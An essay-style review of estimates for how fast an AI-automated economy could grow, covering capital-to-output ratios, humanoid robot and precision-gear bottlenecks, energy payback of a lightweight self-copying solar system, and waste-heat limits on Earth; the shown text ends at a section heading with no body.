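In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used simpler methods to reach an initial doubling time of about a year. One method compares the value of factories and their equipment with the value of what they produce. The note gives these dollar amounts in the wrong units, but this doesn't affect the result because only the ratio matters. Official data show that the amounts should be in trillions. US manufacturers added $2.7 trillion of value in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's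 *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). Government figures in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* put the value of their capital at about $5.5 trillion.

At present operating hours, factories take about two years to produce as much value as their own capital is worth. Longer hours could bring this closer to one year. The capital figure includes software and research, which an economy that was only copying itself would not have to pay for again. But much of what factories make is food, medicine and other goods that can't become capital, and factories also depend on mines, power stations and warehouses. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all private capital except housing at $33.7 trillion in 2022, or 1.3 years of GDP. These ratios are cruder than input-output analysis but give similar answers.

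Davidson and Hadshar's other starting point is the cost of a robot compared with the value of its work. Binder makes a similar comparison. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour, day and night, earns back its price in about six weeks. The economy can't double that quickly, because each doubling also has to reproduce the tools, buildings, materials and power that robots need, and these make up most of the capital.

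Forethought forecasts that growth will then accelerate because a product's cost tends to fall by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. For the growth rate to double after every three doublings of the economy, robots and the rest of their supply chain would have to become about 21% cheaper with each doubling.

Binder's historical calculation is a reason to doubt this acceleration. Manufacturing costs have fallen a great deal since 1947, yet the growth rate possible with free labour has fallen by more than half, because companies saved labour by using more capital. Saving labour would do little to speed growth in an economy where labour was already almost free. Engineers would presumably try to save capital instead, but past experience curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

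### Robot production and precision gears

Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly manufacturers could increase production of each component. They assumed that human engineers and workers would still run the factories, and mostly left out the effect of robots building robots. Their estimates therefore cover the years before an industrial explosion.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time of output |
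|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Growth in humanoid robot output is a poor guide to future growth, because output is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière also studied sudden surges in demand. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Starting a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with huge government spending. If a surge in demand for robots had a similar effect, output of mature types could double every 10 to 16 months.

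Most components would not limit humanoid production. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers each year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the 2025 output, or five doublings.

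This limit comes from the number of gear factories, not from physics. Gear reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times within about three years if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would need unusually good luck.

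Binder's transition model puts the number of robots at roughly 20 million four years after full automation, which is broadly compatible with these numbers. But input-output tables combine thousands of products into a few hundred industries, so they can't show a shortage of one component. For the first few years, a parts list like Denain and Rivière's is probably the better guide.

### Chips and jobs that resist automation

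Chip factories could be a more serious bottleneck than gears, since they take years to build and rely on some of the most complex machinery in the world. Binder, posting online as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small part of total capital, so the economy could make up for their long lead times by building more capacity. In an economy growing at 0.7 per year, resources invested elsewhere could quadruple in two years, so a two-year lag makes a factory's capital about four times as costly, which the economy could afford for one small industry.

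That answer works for an economy that is already growing steadily. It is less convincing for the first few doublings, when the number of robots would depend on chip factories that already existed or were under construction. Binder accepts that such a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry in the tables, and that growth would slow sharply if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing power than expected.

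Some jobs may also be impossible to automate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites the economist Charles Jones's argument that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. As machines take over most tasks, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the economy's spending. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do these jobs. If people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

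In effect, the objection sets a ceiling of twenty-fold growth. That is a little over four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach it in about four years. After that, growth would slow sharply unless AI had learned the remaining tasks by then, as Binder expects. The twenty-fold figure also assumes that everyone can retrain for the remaining jobs.

### Demand, regulation and economists' forecasts

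The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving wasted investment like China's empty cities. Binder sees plenty of demand, since giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Beyond that, Binder's argument depends mainly on rivalry between countries, because one that reinvested less would soon fall behind in military power. Governments might well behave that way, but we can't tell from production tables whether they will.

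Binder also argues that rivalry would make it hard for regulation to stop growth. If one US state banned the robots, factories would open in another, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Even a worldwide agreement would have to hold for as long as any country could get rich by breaking it. But a country that allowed robots would still need chips, machine tools and minerals from elsewhere, and other governments could refuse to sell them. Regulation could therefore slow growth considerably without stopping it everywhere.

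Most economists expect growth far slower than annual doubling. Binder mentions a widely cited estimate by a Nobel laureate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over ten years, and notes that it essentially assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023. That estimate is also for GDP, whereas Binder counts physical output and does not predict GDP, because prices would change too much for the comparison to be meaningful.

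The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth substantially but doubts that even 30% a year could last, mainly because of diminishing returns. In the models that predict explosive growth, output rises in proportion to capital or faster. If it rises even slightly less than proportionally, growth eventually fades. Returns diminish in ordinary economies because companies keep adding machines for a limited number of workers. If an economy could also build its workers, the fixed inputs would be land, minerals and sunlight, which allow several more doublings before they run short.

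The foundation also cites evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity halving every 13 years. This doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which needs no new ideas, but it counts against forecasts in which growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that standard growth models do predict acceleration once AI automates labour, because a larger economy also produces more innovation. The paper treats this prediction as strong evidence but not proof, since other bottlenecks may also be limiting growth today.

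A reader who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that AI will never automate everything, and that they may be right.

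## Energy payback as a limit on industrial growth

The growth rates in the previous section apply to production methods that exist or once existed, and an economy run by AI would presumably invent better ones. Energy limits growth in a way we can estimate without knowing all of those methods, because even an economy with very advanced factories has to spend energy building the power systems that run them. With today's solar panels, the minimum doubling time is about eight months. Binder's design for a much lighter solar power system cuts it to about two weeks, so energy payback does not rule out a very fast industrial explosion.

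### Why growth cannot outpace payback

Suppose that an energy system takes e joules to build for each watt of its average output. If it supplies P watts, and all of that energy goes into building more of the same system, it adds P/e watts of capacity every second:

dP/dt = P/e.

If equipment that supplies one watt takes e joules to build, it supplies that much energy in e seconds. This is the energy payback time, T. The growth rate cannot exceed 1/T, so the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693T. Growth is slower if some of the energy goes to other uses or to replacing worn-out equipment. The limit holds even if labour, land and machinery cost nothing. It doesn't depend on the system's size, so it limits how fast the system can grow but not how large it can get.

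The solar industry once grew faster than this limit allows. Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, report that installed solar capacity grew by 45% a year between 1975 and 2015, a continuous rate of 0.37 per year. In 1992 the payback time was around five years, which allows a rate of only 0.2 per year, so other power stations supplied the difference. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), in about 2008 the industry still used 75% more energy than it produced, and it probably became a net producer in 2012.

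But outside energy doesn't let the economy as a whole exceed the limit. If older power stations supply S watts and the new system supplies P watts, the new system's output can grow at a rate of at most (P + S)/T, where T is its energy payback time. The total supply, P + S, therefore still has a proportional growth rate of at most 1/T.

Energy payback times can also fall. Louwen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that production of one common type of silicon panel could grow sustainably by only about 7% a year. That estimate assumed that making a panel would always take the same amount of energy, but the energy required fell by 12–13% with every doubling of installed capacity.

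### From one sector to the whole economy

An economy can't keep growing faster than its power supply unless it keeps finding ways to use less energy per unit of output. Similar limits apply to other sectors, since steel mills contain steel and machine tools make machine tools. Binder derives them from the input-output equation in the previous section, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, which rearranges to

Mx = x/g, with M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B.

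Here I is the identity matrix. Each entry of M gives the total output of one sector needed to raise another sector's rate of output by one unit. The diagonal entries relate each sector to itself, so they are payback times. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of M. Because no entry is negative, setting some of them to zero can only reduce that eigenvalue and raise the calculated growth rate. If every entry except one sector's payback time T is set to zero, the calculated rate is 1/T, so the real economy cannot grow faster than 1/T.

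Binder calculated the payback times below from US data for 2017, assuming that robots do all the work and that factories run almost constantly.

| Sector | Payback with present fuels | Payback with solar power and electrified industry |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 570 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
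| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Fastest growth of the whole economy* | *1.15 per year* | *0.48 per year* |

The limit is tight for the solar economy. Electricity generation alone restricts growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy can grow at 0.48 per year, doubling every 17 months. With present fuels, the limit is valid but loose. The slowest sector, oil and gas, would allow growth of 9 per year, eight times what the economy can achieve. Even if energy were free, growth would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit it.

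### What today's payback times include

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives an energy payback time of about one year for current solar systems, depending on location. In an earlier edition's comparison of identical rooftop panels around the world, the payback time was 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021).

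Energy payback figures usually credit solar electricity with the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it. In an economy that ran all its industry on its own solar panels, the calculation would have to compare the electricity used to make the panels with the electricity they produce, which can give a longer payback.

They also leave out storage and most of the grid. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) estimates the effect of these in Central Europe for a mix of 80% wind and 20% solar. Without backup, the system returns 11 to 16 times the energy invested in it over its lifetime. One hour of battery storage lowers that to between 7 and 12.5 times, and 24 hours lowers it to between 0.7 and 2.3 times. Below 1, the system never repays the energy invested in it.

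Beck studied what it takes to supply electricity continuously through dark, windless winter weeks. A fast-growing industry could build in a desert and stop its factories at night, though leaving them idle has drawbacks too. Beck's results are a good reason to distrust any payback time that ignores storage, but they don't show that rapid growth requires as much storage as Central Europe does.

### How close materials are to the Gibbs floor

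A payback time depends on how much material a system contains and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. The Gibbs floor limits the second of these. Splitting iron ore into iron and oxygen, for example, takes at least 742 kilojoules for every 112 grams of iron, or 6.6 MJ/kg. Binder uses these values:

| Material | Embodied energy (MJ/kg) | Gibbs floor (MJ/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
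| Aluminium | 76 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Polypropylene | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Silicon power devices | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero | – |

The embodied energies count the fuel burned to generate electricity, which makes aluminium production look less efficient than it is. For the best plants, Binder uses *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors*, which covers the most efficient processes in commercial use. Those plants use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy to make iron and aluminium. The energy used to make copper could in theory fall further, since its minimum is below zero, but crushing the rock still takes energy.

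The polymer figures depend on the raw material. Making polyethylene from water and a source of carbon such as coal takes at least 17.5 MJ/kg. Taking the carbon from carbon dioxide instead would raise the minimum to about 46 MJ/kg.

*How resource-efficient is the global steel industry?* finds that making steel from ore is 29% efficient on average, counting both energy and materials, and that bringing all ore-based production up to the best available standard would save 26% of the energy and materials that steelmaking uses. Use Less Group's *Steel Efficiency Analysis* reports that few significant gains remain after 50 years of intense effort.

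*The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) looked for ways to cut the energy per kilogram of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium by 75%, regardless of cost. The best technology combined with aggressive recycling cut it by only 50–56%. A rapidly growing economy would probably save less, because hardly any of its equipment would be old enough to scrap. MIT News reports that the team already found too little recyclable material in fast-growing developing countries.

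More efficient factories might shorten payback times by a factor of two or three. Using less material could shorten them much more, because layer thickness can vary by orders of magnitude, while energy per kilogram varies far less.

### A solar power system designed to copy itself

Binder found that fossil fuel, nuclear and solar plants could all in principle generate the energy used to build them within days or weeks. But fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, and nuclear plants take a long time to build. Binder therefore designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible.

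Binder's solar panel only has to last a year and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, whereas an ordinary glass-covered panel has to survive decades outdoors and weighs more than 10 kg per square metre. Binder's panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over fields. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of light-absorbing crystal. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use.

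Making the film takes about 4 MJ per square metre. Nearly half of that goes into the plastic and 30% into coatings that keep out moisture, while the perovskite accounts for only 7%. On a sunny site, with an efficiency of 25% and some losses from dust and heat, a square metre delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night. At that rate, the film takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

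Cables and voltage converters add 2 MJ per square metre, which brings the payback to 1.7 days. This is very low by present standards. *Assessing the photovoltaic technology landscape* (Zhou and Carbajales-Dale, 2018) collects estimates of the electricity needed to make everything in a solar power system except the panels, which range from 37 to 206 kilowatt-hours per square metre, or about 130 to 740 MJ. Even the lowest estimate is more than 20 times the total per square metre for Binder's whole field, panels included.

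Most factories would not be next to the panels. To send power 1,000 km, Binder uses aluminium wires on steel towers at ±500,000 volts, which lose about a tenth of the power. For the night, the system stores energy in iron-air batteries. Charging them turns iron ore into iron, and the iron rusts as they discharge. They return only 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but contain about a tenth as much material for the same storage.

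For a system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, the payback time is 10.4 days, of which the panels account for 1.8 days, the electrical equipment for 6.6 and the batteries for 2.0. The table gives Binder's results for other distances.

| Transmission distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
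| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

Storage shortens the payback over long distances. Without it, a line carries the midday peak and is idle all night. Electrical losses rise with the square of the current, so keeping them as low as they would be if storage let the line carry the same energy at a steady rate takes π²/4, or about 2.5, times as much conductor.

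The Gibbs floor of three days or so is a limit for this particular design. A lighter system could beat it.

With an energy payback of 10.4 days and a life of one year, Binder's system returns 35 times the energy invested in it. This is not much more than a current panel, which returns 20 to 30 times the energy invested if it has a payback of one year and lasts 20 to 30 years. The important difference for growth is that Binder's system returns the energy within days, so it can go straight into building the next system.

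Gradual improvement is unlikely to cut the energy payback time of silicon panels from one year to ten days. If the energy needed to make them kept falling by 12–13% per doubling of capacity, this would take about 27 more doublings, far more than the Earth has room for.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy used to make the equipment but not the energy used to build the factories that make it. This omission hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, where the energy used to build a factory is spread over decades of output. It matters more in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because most of its factories are new and have produced very little.

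Suppose one step in production accounts for t days of the payback time. Its plant has a breakeven time of b days, meaning that building it took as much energy as it uses in b days. An economy growing at a rate g per day must expand the plant by a fraction g each day, which takes another gb joules for every joule the step itself uses. The step therefore contributes t(1 + bg) days instead of t.

Aluminium smelting is the largest single contributor. Binder's smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build (a terajoule is a million MJ) and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. That aluminium embodies 62 terajoules, so the cell's breakeven time is about 16 days. Smelting accounts for 2.97 days of the payback time, so the cells add 46g days. Factories for silicon power devices need far more equipment relative to the energy they use. Their breakeven time is 151 days, so they add 17g days even though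 they account for only 0.12 days directly.

Adding up all 36 production steps gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days. Since the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the fastest rate satisfies

10.4g + 154g² = 1.

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. If building factories took no energy, the doubling time would be just over seven days. Factories would still slow growth if the energy needed to make materials fell to the Gibbs floor. If the factories' embodied energy fell in the same proportion as the solar power system's, the doubling time would be about six days, although the energy payback time would be only 3.4 days.

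### Waiting for materials

Energy also has to go into materials before the finished system produces any. Energy spent L days early counts e^(gL) times as much, by the lag equation in the previous section. Binder first assumes all the factories are in one place. Copper and nickel each take a week to refine, but they account for little of the energy, so the average delay is only 2.4 days, much of it spent installing equipment and waiting for sunrise. Factories take longer, usually two to three weeks, and up to five for those with furnaces that must heat up slowly.

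| Design | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| Local use, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Local use, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |

With a doubling time of 16 days, the power supply could grow from its present level to 6 PW in a little over four months, if supplies of materials such as copper and iodine kept up. Panels on all the land on Earth would produce 6 PW.

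In practice, mines, smelters and building sites would be far apart. Materials would pass through two or three stages of transport, so a 12-day delay at each stage would add roughly 30 days. In the lag equation, a 30-day delay alone would stretch a doubling time of 13 days to about 24. Binder's fuller calculation gives doubling times between ten days and a month for the four designs, even with 12 days lost at every stage. With delays this long, faster shipping would speed up growth more than better panels would.

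### How much the estimates could be wrong

Nobody has built this system, and some of its parts have never lasted as long as it requires. Efficiency is the smallest problem. Philipps and Warmuth report efficiencies of 26.9% for perovskite cells in the laboratory and just under 25% for commercial silicon panels. But the film would have to survive a year of sun, rain and wind, and a catalyst in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder expects the batteries to return about 50% of the energy with simpler catalysts, instead of 55%.

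Short lifetimes matter little when growth is this fast, because most of the equipment is new. If the panels lasted only a month, a fleet that doubled every 13 days would need about a quarter more of them, which would add only half a day to the payback time.

Larger errors could come from the energy figures. Binder designed the system with Claude's help, and also used Claude to estimate the lightest workable version of each factory and how long it would take to build. Most of these factories are one to six times lighter, relative to the energy they handle, than their nearest equivalents in the US economy. As a test, Binder assumed factories like today's instead, which raised the doubling time from 13 days to 32.

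If every component and the factories that make it took twice as much energy as Binder estimates, the equation gives a doubling time of 21 days without delays. If everything took ten times as much, the doubling time would be 81 days. That is much longer than two weeks but still about a sixth of Binder's estimate for an economy that runs on today's solar panels.

The most serious gap in Binder's analysis is its treatment of industries outside the power system. Binder assumes plentiful robot labour and doesn't work out how quickly an economy could make robots, computer chips and other complex machines. With present methods, the economy would double only about every five and a half months even if energy were free. Machine tools alone have a payback time of 29 days, which would keep the doubling time to at least 20 days. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much but accepts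 that complex machinery might. A doubling time of two weeks is therefore an estimate of what energy would allow, and other industries could easily make growth slower.

### Power used where it is made

Atomically precise manufacturing, which would build things atom by atom, could lower the limit further. But it would help little with storing power or sending it long distances, because batteries would still be limited by the strength of chemical bonds and wires by the resistance of metals. Binder therefore expects that an economy that stored its power and sent it across a continent would need weeks to double, whatever its machines were made of.

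But very small machines might use sunlight where it falls, without cables, towers or batteries. The thickness of the solar panel would then set the limit, and Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days. Bare perovskite layers, if they could work without protection, would generate as much energy as it took to make them in about two hours. Freitas's airborne replicators would need 3 to 15 hours to gather the energy for a copy, which is also an energy payback time.

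Some algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, so living things already grow about that fast on sunlight. These algae don't produce electricity or build large, rigid structures, and Binder doubts that anything like them could power an industrial economy. Machines that only had to make more of themselves wouldn't need to produce electricity or build such structures.

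## Waste heat as a ceiling on industry and computing

Energy payback limits only how fast a power supply can grow, but waste heat limits how large it can get, at least on Earth. If all new energy came from fusion, doubling power use nine times from today's 20 TW would warm the planet by 6 °C, and about thirteen doublings would bring its surface to the boiling point of water. Several papers estimate how soon growth will reach this limit, and some attribute the short time left to AI. Most of these estimates depend far more on an assumed growth rate than on physics, and the shortest, six and a half years, has almost nothing to do with waste heat.

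### How many doublings are left

The table applies Balbi and Lingam's energy balance to an economy in which all the energy used adds new heat, as with fusion or fossil fuels. The figure in the sunlight row is also the most that a solar economy on Earth could collect.

| Level of energy use | Power (TW) | Doublings from 20 TW | Time at 3% growth | At 15% | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
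| Adds 1 watt per square metre | 510 | 4.7 | 110 years | 22 years | 5 years |
| Warms the surface by 6 °C | 10,000 | 9.0 | 210 years | 42 years | 9 years |
| Warms it by 42 °C | 88,000 | 12.1 | 280 years | 56 years | 12 years |
| Equals all the sunlight Earth intercepts | 174,000 | 13.1 | 300 years | 60 years | 13 years |
| Brings the surface to 100 °C | 220,000 | 13.4 | 310 years | 62 years | 13 years |

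An extra watt per square metre would eventually warm the Earth by about 0.3 °C, which is noticeable but small compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam chose 6 °C and 12 °C of warming as thresholds for habitability. The 6 °C figure comes from ecological models in which extinctions cause further extinctions, so that rapid warming of this size destroys most biodiversity. The 12 °C figure, used in earlier work, is the point at which heat stress would make large areas unlivable for humans and most other mammals. At 42 °C of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space.

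The Earth would eventually settle at these temperatures, but the upper ocean would delay the warming. By a rough calculation, the delay is less than a decade at 3% growth and one to three years if energy use doubles yearly.

Fossil fuels would run out before an economy reached the bottom of the table. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the world's coal, oil and gas resources hold about 640,000 exajoules. With 3% growth, they would run out soon after waste heat passed 1 watt per square metre, and with yearly doubling, soon after it passed the 6 °C level. By then, the carbon dioxide from burning them would have done much more damage than the waste heat. Deuterium, the form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn, holds about 25 million times as much energy, so an economy that ran on it would overheat the planet long before it ran short of fuel.

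### Where the short countdowns come from

Counting from 1800, Balbi and Lingam find that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their limit on the power such a civilisation could use corresponds to at most 10¹⁵ watts. That figure looks like a mistake, because their own energy balance gives only 0.6 °C of warming at that power, but it does not affect the growth times.

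Nachtrieb and Smith get a much shorter time by assuming growth of 15% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of data centres. At that rate, their formula predicts that the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years. The formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, so the Earth starts at about −18 °C and has further to warm. Correcting this shortens the time by five years.

The starting point matters more. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the 15% growth rate to all the world's energy use, although they report that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. According to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. If their electricity use grew by 15% a year from there, it would take 39 years to reach 20 TW, and boiling would be 106 years away in Nachtrieb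 and Smith's formula instead of 67.

Annual growth of 15% is reasonable for the next few years. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of about 14% a year, and AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. But the agency also reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, and a decade of growth is not enough to infer a century of it. Nachtrieb and Smith say that high electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a lack of training data could slow growth. They also run a simulation in which energy use keeps growing until deuterium runs out in 2200, decades after the planet would have boiled according to their own formula.

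Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, an economics discussion paper published by IZA, estimates that waste heat would reach the lethal limit, the boiling level, about 30 years after the invention of superintelligence. The calculation starts from 18 TW and assumes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast, or 31.5%. Naudé also gives a figure of 26 years, but the last step of that calculation mistakenly divides by 35% instead of 31.5%. The same growth passes the 6 °C level after 20 years, so people would be in serious trouble well before either date.

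The nine-tenths figure is doubtful. Naudé describes it as a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one changes when the other does. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the first edition of the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which is now in its 75th. Energy use grew about two-thirds as fast as the economy, and with that ratio Naudé's 30 years becomes 40. The IEA expects the link to be weaker still for AI in the near term, because the extra growth would come mainly from services in rich countries. It estimates that an AI boom would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1–4%. An economy that was building robots and factories would presumably need much more energy.

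The 35% figure is an assumption. Energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and at that rate it would take more than 500 years to match the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

### Growth after energy use stops growing

Murphy calculates that energy growth of 2.3% a year would boil the Earth in just over 400 years, and presents this as an absurd result, not a forecast. Murphy expects energy use to peak much sooner, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels decline. The calculation is the first step in an argument about whether the economy could keep growing after energy use stopped growing.

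Suppose that half of all spending goes on physical goods such as food, fuel and materials, and that their supply can no longer increase. If the economy still grows tenfold each century, all the growth has to come from things like counselling, art and software. Physical goods make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Necessities would then be almost free, even though their supply had not grown. Murphy finds this absurd, because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Prices of necessities would instead settle at some minimum share of income, and the economy would stop growing soon afterwards, probably within a century.

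The argument that growth can't continue forever without more energy is good, but it is less convincing about when growth would have to stop. That date depends on how small a share of income necessities can take and on how economists count improvements in quality. How long growth can continue without more energy hardly matters for an industrial explosion, because robots, factories and weapons are physical goods. A ceiling on energy limits how many of them can run, whatever happens to the price of services such as counselling.

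### How much heat solar power adds

An economy that ran on sunlight would add less heat than the table assumes, because panels warm the planet only by being darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam write the added heat as

Q = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ),

where P is the power collected, A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects and Aₛ is the fraction that the panels reflect. With A at 0.3 and perfectly black panels, each joule collected adds 0.3 joules of heat. That allows only 1.7 more doublings than fusion before the planet reaches the same temperature. If black panels covered the whole Earth and absorbed every ray, the planet would warm by about 27 °C.

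The formula assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power, so Balbi and Lingam call the result a lower bound. For real panels, the heat added per joule of electricity is roughly the difference in reflectivity between ground and panel, divided by the panel's efficiency. A panel that reflects 5% of the light and converts 25% of it adds about 1.2 joules of heat per joule of electricity in a pale desert that reflects 35%. The same panel adds about 0.3 joules over a forest that reflects 12%, and almost nothing over the sea. The true figures are somewhat lower, since clouds and air absorb part of the light that the ground reflects. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 joules of heat per joule of electricity.

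Zhu and Zhu (2026) slightly overstate the case in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* when they call solar power "thermodynamically safe". It is safe at present scales, but at the scale of Binder's largest system, the panels would darken the Earth's surface enough to matter. If panels covered all the land on Earth and absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight falling on it, they would add about 5.5 watts per square metre averaged over the globe, enough for 1.7 °C of warming. Getting the same 6 PW from fusion would cause 3.5 °C of warming, not counting losses in the power plants. Paler panels or brighter ground between them could cancel much of the warming from solar power.

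Wind and hydroelectric power also use energy that would have become heat anyway, but Balbi and Lingam doubt that these sources could supply an economy that kept growing exponentially.

Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming it down doesn't have the same advantage. That light would otherwise have missed the Earth, so all of it counts as new heat, just like energy from fusion.

### Efficiency and sunshades

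More efficient machines let an economy do more with the same energy, but they don't change how much heat the planet can shed. A tenfold gain in efficiency, which is more than Murphy expects in most uses, would allow only 3.3 more doublings of output, although computing has room for larger gains.

Reducing the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface would allow more waste heat to be released without extra warming. Balbi and Lingam mention putting particles in the upper atmosphere, placing shades in orbit and moving the Earth further from the Sun. Cancelling 1 watt per square metre of waste heat would take a 0.4% cut in incoming sunlight, which is a modest amount of geoengineering. Cancelling the heat that causes 6 °C of warming would take a cut of about 9%.

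Even blocking all sunlight would allow only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat without any warming, which is 12.6 doublings from today. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas calculates a more extreme case, a black Earth with no atmosphere inside a perfect mirror that keeps out all sunlight. At today's average temperature, it could shed about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 13.3 doublings from today. No arrangement of shades and mirrors can raise this limit, because a surface of the Earth's size and temperature cannot radiate more heat.

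An engineer willing to block all sunlight from reaching the planet could gain about four more doublings than one who accepted 6 °C of warming. Plants would die long before the planet went completely dark, and an economy running on ground-based solar power would lose its supply. Freitas concludes that only moving into space avoids the limit in the end.

### Moving industry into space

Industry in space can spread its heat over a much larger area, but it still has to radiate that heat. An ideal flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator at that temperature, though a hotter radiator could be smaller.

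Zhu and Zhu point out that launches release heat too, so an orbiting data centre must run long enough to spare the Earth more heat than its launch produced. If a rocket burns 500 MJ of fuel for each kilogram it delivers, and the equipment uses 50 watts per kilogram, this takes about four months, so launch heat is only a minor obstacle. Building the equipment in space from lunar or asteroid material would avoid most of that heat.

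Once industry has left the Earth, the next ceiling is the Sun's total output, 44 doublings above present energy use. To use it all, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with collectors. A complete shell at the Earth's distance would have about 550 million times the Earth's surface area, and would reach about 120 °C if it radiated only outwards. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, energy use growing at 15% a year would reach this ceiling in about 200 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 44 years, only 31 more than it would take to reach the sunlight ceiling on Earth.

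Once a civilisation expands beyond the Sun, the speed of light limits how fast it can grow. The maximum annual growth rate is r = 3c/R, where c is the speed of light and R is the radius of the civilisation's territory. Growth of 3% a year can therefore continue until the radius reaches 100 light years, and growth of 15% until it reaches 20 light years. Nachtrieb and Smith's model puts these limits about 1,340 and 240 years from now, respectively. An economy that doubled every year would barely benefit from other stars. The nearest is just over four light years away, so the economy would have to grow about nineteenfold before a ship travelling at the speed of light arrived there.

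Slower growth runs into the same problem later. Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,400 years. But even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) adds that turning all the galaxy's other ordinary matter into stars would sustain this growth for only about 50 more years, even if the conversion took no resources.

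### The 6.5-year countdown

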